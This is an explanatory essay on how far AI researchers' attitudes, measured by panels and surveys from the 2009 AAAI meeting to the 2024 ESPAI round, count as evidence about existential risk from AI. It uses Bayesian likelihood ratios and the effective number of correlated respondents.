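# How much weight AI researchers' attitudes deserve as evidence about AI risk

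## What it means to treat researchers' attitudes as evidence

For decades, colleagues and pollsters have asked some AI researchers in universities and companies whether machines might escape human control. Journalists, officials and campaigners cite the answers when they argue about how dangerous AI is. Much of that argument is about the risk claim, the proposition that without much more safety work, advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. For years, people who doubted the risk claim pointed out that AI researchers seemed unconcerned about it. More recently, people who accept it have pointed out that many researchers now seem concerned. Both groups appeal to the field-wide attitude, meaning the distribution of belief, concern and attention among AI researchers, rather than what a few prominent people say.

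The risk claim is conditional and has no date attached. Someone can accept it and still expect the future to go well, because they expect the safety work to get done in time. They can also accept it and think advanced AI is eighty years away. Someone else might reject it because they think such machines will never exist, that ordinary engineering will keep them under control, or that they will do great harm but not permanent harm. A survey that records only when researchers expect advanced AI, or only how hopeful or worried they feel, captures a small part of these views.

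### Four attitudes under one name

People who talk about what researchers "think of AI risk" tend to conflate believing the risk claim, worrying about it, ranking it above other concerns, and working on it. A researcher can do some of these without the others, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, contains several examples. The roboticist Hans Moravec believed something close to the risk claim without worrying about it. He predicted that machines would surpass humans by 2050 and end human dominance, and he welcomed this because he regarded intelligent robots as our evolutionary heirs. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher whom the press often presented as a sceptic, told the American broadcaster NPR that even a small chance of some of these scenarios would justify time and effort. Stuart Armstrong worked on the control of superintelligent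 machines even though he had given the latest arrival date for human-level AI in his own table of predictions. A researcher who finds the risk claim quite plausible may still rank surveillance or unemployment first, because there is something to do about them this year.

Indifference means expressing no concern about a risk and doing no work on it, whether because a researcher has considered the risk and doubts it or because they have never examined it. Engagement means expressing concern about a risk or directing research, teaching or public action at it. Outsiders can observe both, but belief is harder to see. Anyone arguing from researchers' attitudes therefore has to infer what researchers believe from their behaviour, and then infer what is true about the risk from those beliefs.

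### Why a layperson might ask them

Most people cannot check the case for or against the risk claim on their own, because they do not know how training shapes a system's behaviour, how fast the methods are improving, or whether a proposed safeguard would hold. AI researchers know more about all of this, so it seems sensible to defer to them, as one defers to structural engineers about a bridge. To defer to a group is to move one's own estimate towards theirs because of who they are, without assessing their reasons.

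Katja Grace leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated poll of authors at leading AI venues. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey's methods, she gives two reasons for asking researchers at all. First, people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If it were true, she writes, this would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured, so it is worth checking. Second, governments have to rely on guesses about the future whether they rush a technology or regulate it carefully. Grace would often rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. She considers the survey's numbers rough, and thinks they are often a better reason to analyze the danger urgently than to act on the exact figures.

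The comparison with engineers is weaker than it looks, though. Engineers can learn from a long record of which bridges stood and which fell, while AI researchers are judging the risk of an outcome that has never happened. That risk also depends partly on how much safety work companies and governments will pay for, and a doctorate in machine learning is no special preparation for predicting that.

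In a comment under his post, Alexander objected to people who distrust AI researchers' warnings because insiders are biased and distrust everyone else's because outsiders are ignorant, since holding both views rules out ever trusting anyone. One reader replied that both suspicions could be correct. That is possible, but then nobody's attitude would be strong evidence for or against AI risk, including the sceptics' lack of concern.

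### The 2009 AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on the long-term future of the field in 2008, when Horvitz was its president. AAAI lists 25 panel members, most of whom met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

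In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, their interim report as chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that had looked at these fears suggested telling the public about the low likelihood of radical outcomes and "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". It also wanted attention to return to shorter-term problems. Yet the panellists felt that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was. The panel therefore showed some support for research on risks that it mostly doubted, worried little about and ranked below shorter-term problems.

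The interim report has two weaknesses as evidence. Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the rationale for the scientists' comfort but did not set it out, and they did not say how many scientists held each view. The scientists' views did differ. David McAllester, who chaired the focus group on pace and control, thought machines would inevitably come to design better versions of themselves, and according to a newspaper report quoted by Slate Star Codex, he called the result an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

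The New York Times covered the panel under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists among the press coverage. But Bart Selman, the other chair, recalled in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the general sentiment favoured careful study without urgency. He added that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist. He also reported that five years later a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

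### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups to get numerical estimates instead of impressions. They reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would exist. They then asked respondents to assume that it would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

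| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of "on balance bad" | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, 2011 | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences, 2012 | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
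| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that the development turns out bad or extremely bad. But two thirds of the counted replies came from people who had attended conferences on general AI or the philosophy of AI, and they were much more pessimistic than the others. The figure was 21% among the most-cited authors, the group closest to what most people mean by "leading AI researchers", and 29 of them responded. Some people declined to respond because of their opinions. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

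Even so, 21% is far from indifference, and there was older evidence of the same kind. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973. About half of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

Neither poll measured the risk claim. Müller and Bostrom's respondents presumably factored in the precautions they expected people to take, so an optimist about safety work could accept the risk claim in full and still give a low number. Müller and Bostrom also said they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to make well-founded predictions. They still argued that experts' belief that superintelligence was likely within decades and quite possibly bad "should be reason enough to do research" on its impact. This is an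 early form of the inference from concern. They then added, without relying on the survey, that they knew of no compelling reason why progress should halt or why superintelligent systems should be good for humanity.

### "Real experts do not worry"

The popular form of the opposite inference appeared at about the same time. Alexander recalled that in 2007 people told him to come back when anyone besides internet cranks believed in AI risk. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said publicly that they were concerned, people told him instead that a few businessmen and academics might believe in it, but the real experts never would.

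Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) is a clear example of treating researchers' attitudes as evidence. The magazine's writer put questions about superintelligence to Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, and to the founders of the start-up Vicarious. He concluded that if the people most familiar with AI treat superintelligence as a low-priority research topic, nobody should let Gates convince them otherwise. He was inferring what people should believe about superintelligence from how researchers rank it as a research topic. But he also found that the common thread in their answers was time, and a researcher who expects a problem in fifty years has a reason not to work on it this year, even if the problem is real.

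Alexander answered with a list of eminent researchers who had voiced concern or expected machines to take over, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. A few such names are enough to disprove the claim that "no real experts" were concerned, but they can't show how common the concern was, and Alexander had hand-picked his names, as the journalists had theirs. More usefully, he observed that the two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. LeCun himself had said that people should think about the risk and design precautions even if it was very unlikely and very far off. Alexander thought the dispute was about when to start preparing.

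### The Etzioni poll and the reply

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI and a member of the 2009 panel, set out to show with data that experts did not share Bostrom's fears. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. In March AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers whom the society honours for sustained contributions, usually over ten years or more. Eighty replied, a response rate of 41%. There was one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and went on: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Respondents seem to have chosen among four answers:

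| Answer | Share | Number of people (from the shares) |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying, in effect, that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. Stuart Russell, one of the 54 people who had ticked "in more than 25 years", did think it was a threat. He and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their basic objection was that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat.

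His conclusion needed two further steps, both his own. He called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which let him add the 67.5% who chose that answer to the 25% who had answered "never". He then assumed that anything beyond that horizon posed no danger. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by this reasoning, one should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The same method would have counted Bostrom as unworried, because he thought the typical expert's dates gave too little probability to late arrival. Dafoe and Russell added that the same data would have supported the headline that 75% of experts consider superintelligent AI inevitable.

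The question also hid people's uncertainty by asking for a single best guess. The median member of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited group gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. Someone with those views would have ticked "more than 25 years" in 2016 while thinking an earlier arrival entirely possible.

The 20 people who answered "never" in the poll rejected a premise of most versions of the risk claim. Their answers are evidence against the claim, though limited because they come from only 20 people. The other 60 accepted the premise, but their answers don't show whether they accepted the rest of the claim. A later post on Slate Star Codex noted that short timelines and high estimates of risk are only modestly correlated, so one cannot infer people's estimates of risk from their timelines.

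Dafoe and Russell also overreached a little. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors who answered Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Müller and Bostrom's paper reports only averages, not that share, and more than half of the 29 respondents could be as few as 15 people. In a response dated 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should use data to assess statements about AI risk and that his article had offered some, but he did not explain how a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive bears on whether it would be dangerous.

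How soon general AI might arrive does matter for setting priorities, and Etzioni's case would have been fairer if it had stopped there. The Obama administration took roughly this position in October 2016. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted the administration's report, which put general AI decades away and concluded that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by a research institute that works on AI risk, quoted President Obama's view that general AI was still a reasonably long way off, but that there was "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show it coming. One can dispute this ranking of priorities, for instance because the safety work might itself take decades, but it does not depend on the risk claim being false.

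To use researchers' attitudes as evidence for or against a claim about AI risk, an analyst has to judge how much those attitudes should change an estimate. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The analyst needs surveys that ask a known population about the claim itself, and needs to find out whether unconcerned researchers have examined the claim or never looked into it. The analyst also has to check who entered the field or answered the survey because of their views, who has a career or money at stake, and how many of the opinions come from the same few sources. Researchers' past judgement on comparable questions matters too. A change in attitude may come from the wording of a question or the content of a course rather than from new evidence. Open letters and public changes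 of mind need the same checks. The analyst then has to combine whatever weight remains with the arguments for and against the claim, without counting an argument again each time a researcher repeats it.

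## Calculating how far an attitude should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

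odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

Odds convert back into a probability when divided by one plus the odds. Odds of 1 to 4 are 0.25, and 0.25/1.25 is 20%. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the estimate, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, because the observation was equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true.

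### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose an analyst gives the risk claim a probability of 20% and then learns whether AI researchers as a group are indifferent or engaged. If the claim is true, she puts the chance of finding them indifferent at 60%, because people often overlook real dangers until the harm starts. If it is false, she puts that chance at 90%, because there would be little for researchers to notice. The chance of finding them engaged is therefore 40% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false.

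| Observation | Probability if the risk claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 1 to 6 | 14.3% |
| Engagement | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Indifference is weak evidence against the claim here, because she expected to see it in most cases even if the claim was true. Engagement is much stronger evidence for the claim, because she would seldom expect it if the claim was false.

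Two people can agree on these ratios and still end up far apart if they start with different estimates. Observing engagement moves someone who starts at 1% to about 4%, and someone who starts at 80% to 94%. Both have learned the same thing from researchers, so their remaining disagreement comes from whatever led them to their starting estimates.

### If concern counts for the claim, its absence counts against

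Before she looks, the analyst can work out how likely she is to see each attitude. The probability of indifference is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84, so the probability of engagement is 0.16. The average of her two possible final estimates, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.84 × 14.3% + 0.16 × 50% = 12% + 8% = 20%, which equals her starting estimate.

This happens with any set of inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the law its name and a short derivation. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the observation. H can be true together with E or true without it, and the probabilities of those two cases add up to the probability of H:

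P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the estimate before looking, and the right side is the average of the possible estimates after looking. If one outcome would raise the estimate, the other must lower it, and the two changes must be equal in size once each is multiplied by its probability. Our analyst will probably see indifference and lower her estimate by 5.7 percentage points, but she has a small chance of seeing engagement and raising it by 30. Both products are 4.8 points.

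Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the law is a witch trial. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that accusers took both a wicked life and a virtuous life as proof of guilt, because they said witches take care to seem virtuous. Anyone who saw only one trial would have heard only half of this reasoning, and that half might have sounded sensible.

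Arguments that cite AI researchers' attitudes can be inconsistent when people make them years apart. A sceptic who cited researchers' silence in 2007 cannot consistently call their concern irrelevant now. Someone who cites their concern today has to accept that their silence in 2007 was evidence against the risk claim, even if very weak evidence.

The law also applies to changes that people expect. Suppose an analyst in 2015 was sure that researchers would grow more worried as AI systems improved, whether or not the risk claim was true. When they do, their worry has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for her, so she should hardly change her estimate. If she was also sure that she would find their worry convincing, she should have raised her estimate in 2015.

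### Three answers and an argument on LessWrong

Readers of the community blog LessWrong once argued about this law when discussing researchers' answers to questions about AI. Between 2011 and 2013 Alexander Kruel, who wrote there as XiXiDu, e-mailed the questions to people working in AI and related fields, and *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* collects the results. In a question close to the risk claim, he asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done" AI, meaning a general AI that can modify itself and is not provably safe. In one round Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories answered less than 1%, and Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, answered 0.1%. The AI researcher Pat Hayes answered zero and called the idea ludicrous.

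One reader found the round a little depressing. Another asked why, since experts' optimism should make everyone more confident that humanity will survive. A more pessimistic reader replied that the answers could be bad news for anyone with reason to expect trouble, because people who deny a threat are less likely to prevent it. Someone then objected that this violated conservation of expected evidence, because a person can't be depressed both by hearing that we are all going to die and by hearing that everything will be fine. The pessimist answered that only the reassurance was depressing, and that hearing researchers acknowledge more risk would be encouraging.

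The pessimist was right about the law, since the two reactions went in opposite directions. The confusion arose because the readers were talking about two propositions, the risk claim and humanity's survival. Survival also depends on whether anyone does the safety work, so researchers' indifference can lower the probability of both propositions.

The worked example shows when researchers' indifference is worse news about survival than their engagement. If AI endangers humanity only when the risk claim is true, the answer depends on how likely the analyst already thought the claim was. The analyst in the example ends at 14.3% if researchers are indifferent and at 50% if they are engaged. For her, indifference is worse news only if engaged researchers would cut the chance of disaster, given that the claim is true, by more than 71% compared with indifferent ones. An analyst who starts at 90%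 ends at 85.7% or 97.3%, so a cut of 12% is enough. It therefore made sense that three calm experts would depress a reader who was already confident of the danger and cheer an undecided one.

Some readers also looked for reasons to discount experts' calm. One suggested asking experts whether they knew certain formal theories of optimal AI, such as Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that searches over all computable hypotheses. An expert who had never met these theories might think self-improving AI was nowhere in sight for that reason alone. Hayes replied that he knew the theories but did not consider them directly relevant to actual AI practice. If we would have taken his doubt less seriously had he not known them, we have to take it more seriously because he did, though possibly only a little.

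### Disagreement about the inputs

People who argue about AI researchers disagree about how probable the researchers' attitudes are under each hypothesis, although they seldom put it that way. Few of them would dispute the multiplication.

Hayes, for example, thought the actual risks negligible and attributed people's perception of them to the popularity of ideas such as the "singularity". If he was right about the influence of popular ideas, researchers could easily become engaged even if the risk claim is false. Suppose the analyst accepts this and raises the probability of engagement, given that the claim is false, from 0.1 to 0.3. Engagement then raises her estimate from 20% to only 25%. But the probability of indifference, given that the claim is false, falls from 0.9 to 0.7, so indifference lowers her estimate only to 17.6%. A sceptic who attributes researchers' concern to the popularity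 of such ideas must therefore also treat their indifference as weaker evidence against the risk.

In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that the probability of engagement is low if the claim is false. The commenter wrote that roughly no respected doctors worry about witches' curses as a threat to public health, while nearly all climate scientists worry about carbon dioxide. The share of leading AI researchers who worry about catastrophe is somewhere in between and far from negligible. The comparison shows that experts don't worry about just anything, but it doesn't establish a figure like 0.1, because curses are an easy case. A fair test would use hazards that were plausible but turned out not to exist.

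How many researchers have thought about the question matters at least as much. The table below keeps the 20% starting point and changes only the two probabilities of engagement. All inputs are again illustrative.

| Assumption | Engagement if true | Engagement if false | Estimate after engagement | Estimate after indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% | 14.3% |
| Fashion produces much of the concern | 0.4 | 0.3 | 25% | 17.6% |
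| Hardly anyone has examined the claim | 0.05 | 0.02 | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| Nearly everyone has examined it carefully | 0.8 | 0.1 | 66.7% | 5.3% |

In this table, researchers' indifference lowers the estimate by half a percentage point if hardly any of them have examined the claim, and by almost 15 points if nearly all of them have. People who disagreed about whether that indifference was reassuring may have made different assumptions about how many researchers had examined the claim.

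The analyst also has to describe her observation precisely. In a field of many thousands, "some eminent researchers are worried" is very likely to be true whether or not the claim about risk is, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Chance or a few eccentrics are much less likely to produce "half of a random sample are worried", so its ratio could be far from 1. An analyst who learns that half the sample is worried but updates as if she had learned only that some researchers are, or does the reverse, will misjudge the evidence even if her probabilities are sensible.

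### Why more researchers add little

So far the observation has been the attitude of researchers as a group. The analyst can't apply the ratios to individuals by multiplying once for each person, because one researcher's attitude may depend on another's. The second researcher's ratio has to take into account that the first is engaged. If the second simply adopted the first one's opinion, the correct ratio is 1. Treating each person as fresh evidence leads to conclusions that are suspiciously strong for so few people. If a single engaged researcher had a ratio of 4, five of them would have a ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024, and would move the analyst from 20% to 99.6%. Five indifferent researchers would move her down to 3.2%.

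The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each person votes correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of three people is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If p is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right in a larger group. With p = 0.4, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

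A reader who gives a survey more weight because thousands of researchers answered it may be relying on something like this theorem without knowing it. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2021) limits the theorem's optimistic message to "suitable circumstances", and independence is the one most in doubt here. Independence means that, once the correct answer is fixed, knowing one person's vote doesn't help you predict anyone else's. Shared evidence can break this condition. Suppose most researchers follow the same body of evidence, and evidence of that kind is misleading one time in five. The majority will then be wrong about one time in five, however many of them vote.

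It would be hard to find researchers who are both competent and independent. In an earlier review, also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argued that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension, and they doubted the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. AI researchers become competent by reading the same papers and learning the same methods, so the competent ones tend to make the same mistakes.

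### The effective number of respondents

Surveys of AI researchers usually collect probabilities instead of votes, so a result about averages fits them better than a result about majorities. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. When every pair of experts has the same correlation, the formula for that smaller number follows from the variance of a mean.

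Suppose each of n researchers gives an estimate that equals the right answer plus an error. (For an event that can happen only once, take the right answer to be the probability that an ideally competent judge of the evidence would give.) The errors average out to zero over many questions of this kind. Each has variance σ², the average of its square, and any two have a correlation of ρ. When ρ is 0 the errors are unrelated, and when it is 1 everybody makes the same error. The variance of the average estimate is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², divided by n²:

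variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With m independent researchers the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of respondents:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.05, a survey can count as at most 20 independent people, however many researchers reply. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 1,580 ESPAI respondents in 2024 and 2,778 in 2023. The next table compares these two groups with the 29 most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey.

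| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 29 respondents | 1,580 respondents | 2,778 respondents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 1,580 | 2,778 | none |
| 0.01 | 22.7 | 94.1 | 96.6 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 12.1 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.05, the 1,198 additional people in 2023 add about as much evidence as a tenth of one independent researcher. The 29 most-cited authors provide more than half as much evidence as all 2,778 respondents. If a typical researcher's error is 20 percentage points, the average of 2,778 independent answers would typically be off by 0.4 points. With the correlation of 0.05, it would typically be off by 4.5 points.

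Large surveys are still useful for measuring what researchers think, and a random sample of 2,778 does this more precisely than one of 29. The correlation matters later, when someone uses the average opinion to estimate the risk.

The figure of 0.05 is an assumption, and nobody can check it against the survey, because calculating the correlation between researchers' errors requires knowing the right answer. Wide disagreement among respondents does not establish the correlation either, because it reflects only the part of each person's error that others do not share. If every answer were higher or lower by the same amount, the spread would be unchanged.

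Experts in other fields can agree closely. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the magazine's advertising sales, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. It also cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, and concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. It would be a mistake to put these figures straight into the formula, where they would make any survey of AI researchers count as only one or two people. They are correlations between experts' answers, which can be high simply because the experts are right. The correlation between their errors could be much lower. Still, 0.05 is not an extreme assumption for the correlation between the errors of people with overlapping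 training and reading.

Language models are an extreme case. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put ESPAI's extinction question to 241 models from 33 developers and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023. He warned that the models' answers were not independent judgements, because they probably reflect training data that includes published polls of experts. Any resemblance between the two sets of answers could therefore come from the models repeating the researchers' own figures, and asking another thousand models would not make the answers independent.

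A better way to add information is to ask different kinds of people. Broomell and Budescu report decision researcher Robin Hogarth's finding that additional experts are more useful if they lower the average correlation in the group. If a second large group has errors that are also correlated at 0.05 with each other but are unrelated to AI researchers' errors, averaging the two groups with equal weight raises the upper limit from 20 to 40. Even a modest number of such people would help more than doubling the number of AI researchers, if they were about as good at answering the question.

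### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every respondent as equally accurate and every pair as equally correlated. A real field has clusters, such as the students of one supervisor or the staff of one company, and some people in it know far more about the question than others. The formula also uses only variance, which describes errors poorly when a few are enormous.

In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined forecasts by panels of experts on quantities whose true values were known, and found percentage errors so prone to extremes that their averages might not stabilize as a panel grew. Larger panels were better at giving ranges that contained the true value as often as they should, but had worse average percentage errors. Agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel would perform. This is a reason to doubt that a narrow spread of opinion about AI risk is a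 sign of accuracy, although the experts were not judging anything like human extinction.

The most important omission is bias. The derivation assumed errors that average out to zero, and Broomell and Budescu likewise assume unbiased judges. If every AI researcher instead puts the risk 10 percentage points too low, the average will be 10 points too low with 29 respondents, 2,778 or the entire field, even if all their other errors are completely independent. The same applies if they all put the risk too high.

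If an analyst suspects a shared bias but cannot guess its direction, she can treat it as a large common error and use a higher ρ, which lowers the effective number. If she has reason to think the bias runs in one direction, for instance because researchers' salaries depend on the public's trust in AI, she should adjust the average before using it. She cannot determine the size of that correction from the survey responses alone.

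## Finding out what AI researchers think

Most of the numbers in current arguments about what AI researchers think come from two large surveys, which people tend to cite against each other. In the latest round of ESPAI, about half of the researchers put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. In a survey by University College London (UCL), roughly one researcher in thirty named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. The two teams asked different groups different questions, so both results can be accurate.

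### How ESPAI works

Katja Grace and her co-workers choose whom to invite to their surveys from the authors at leading venues. For the 2016 survey they used everyone who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors they contacted responded, a rate of 21%. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal and wrote to around 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited.

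Organisers who invite people from author lists don't have to decide who counts as an expert, but a student with one accepted paper is then as likely to be invited as a famous professor. The 2023 respondents had worked in their main area of AI for a median of only five years. The method also leaves out people who train large models at companies that have stopped publishing.

A survey invitation has to attract researchers without appealing especially to the worried ones. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks. The team also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50, hoping to hear from people with no special interest in the subject. Before sending out the survey, they had test respondents think aloud while answering, to learn how they understood the questions.

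Each respondent then takes a random path through the questionnaire. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of the respondents, which lets the team ask more questions without making the survey longer. It also lets them test wordings. If two random groups get different versions of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. Some readers saw that only a quarter of respondents had answered a question about extinction within a hundred years and concluded that the rest had skipped it. In fact the rest had received one of two other versions. The three versions ask for the following probabilities:

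- The general question asks how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.
- The control question asks how likely it is that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause the same outcome.
- The century question repeats the general question but adds a limit of 100 years.

Every respondent also gets a question about the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity, with "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" as one possible outcome.

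The control question comes closest to the risk claim, because the general question also covers people deliberately using AI to kill everyone. But none of these questions, nor Müller and Bostrom's, includes the condition "without much more safety work", so a low answer doesn't necessarily mean that a respondent rejects the risk claim.

### The answers from 2016 to 2024

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median answers |
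|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% (long-run outcome) |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% (long-run outcome), 5% (general), 10% (control) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% (long-run outcome), 5% (general), 10% (control), 5% (century) |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% (general) |

The team ran the latest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures below come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site that reported on the paper, so they deserve slightly less confidence than the earlier ones. The team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses, and then removed people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the general question was 18.3%, well above the median, because a minority of respondents gave high numbers. Of the 1,489 people who answered across all three versions, 51% gave at least 10%, and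 26% gave at least 25%.

Even if those 1,489 people were a random sample of authors, the true share who would say 10% or more could be anywhere from about 48% to 54%. So it is fair to say that half of the researchers gave such an answer, but not that most did.

The researchers' median estimate doubled from 5% to 10% in a year, but their views may have changed less than this suggests. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, and probably few choose a figure between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher. The proportion who answered 10% or higher is more informative. It was between 37.8% and 51.4% in 2023, depending on the question, and 51% in 2024, so it rose by at most about 13 percentage points and possibly much less. The mix of respondents may also have changed, because a smaller proportion of the invited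 authors replied in 2024.

In both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median probability given for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the second includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted himself. Still, mentioning a specific cause seems to have made extinction sound more likely, and the difference was as large as the change between 2023 and 2024.

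*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey in which Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers a similar question. The researchers' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the ESPAI rounds before and after, as AI Impacts notes in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

Portfolio adds that the 2024 sample probably contains too few people from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. It is hard to tell how this affects the result. In the 2023 data, Grace found medians of at least 5% in both industry and academia, but "industry" covers many companies that have never trained a frontier model.

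### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues reject ESPAI's approach. They think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. The UCL team instead asked about hopes, fears and responsibilities, and borrowed some questions from surveys of the British public so it could compare researchers' answers with the public's.

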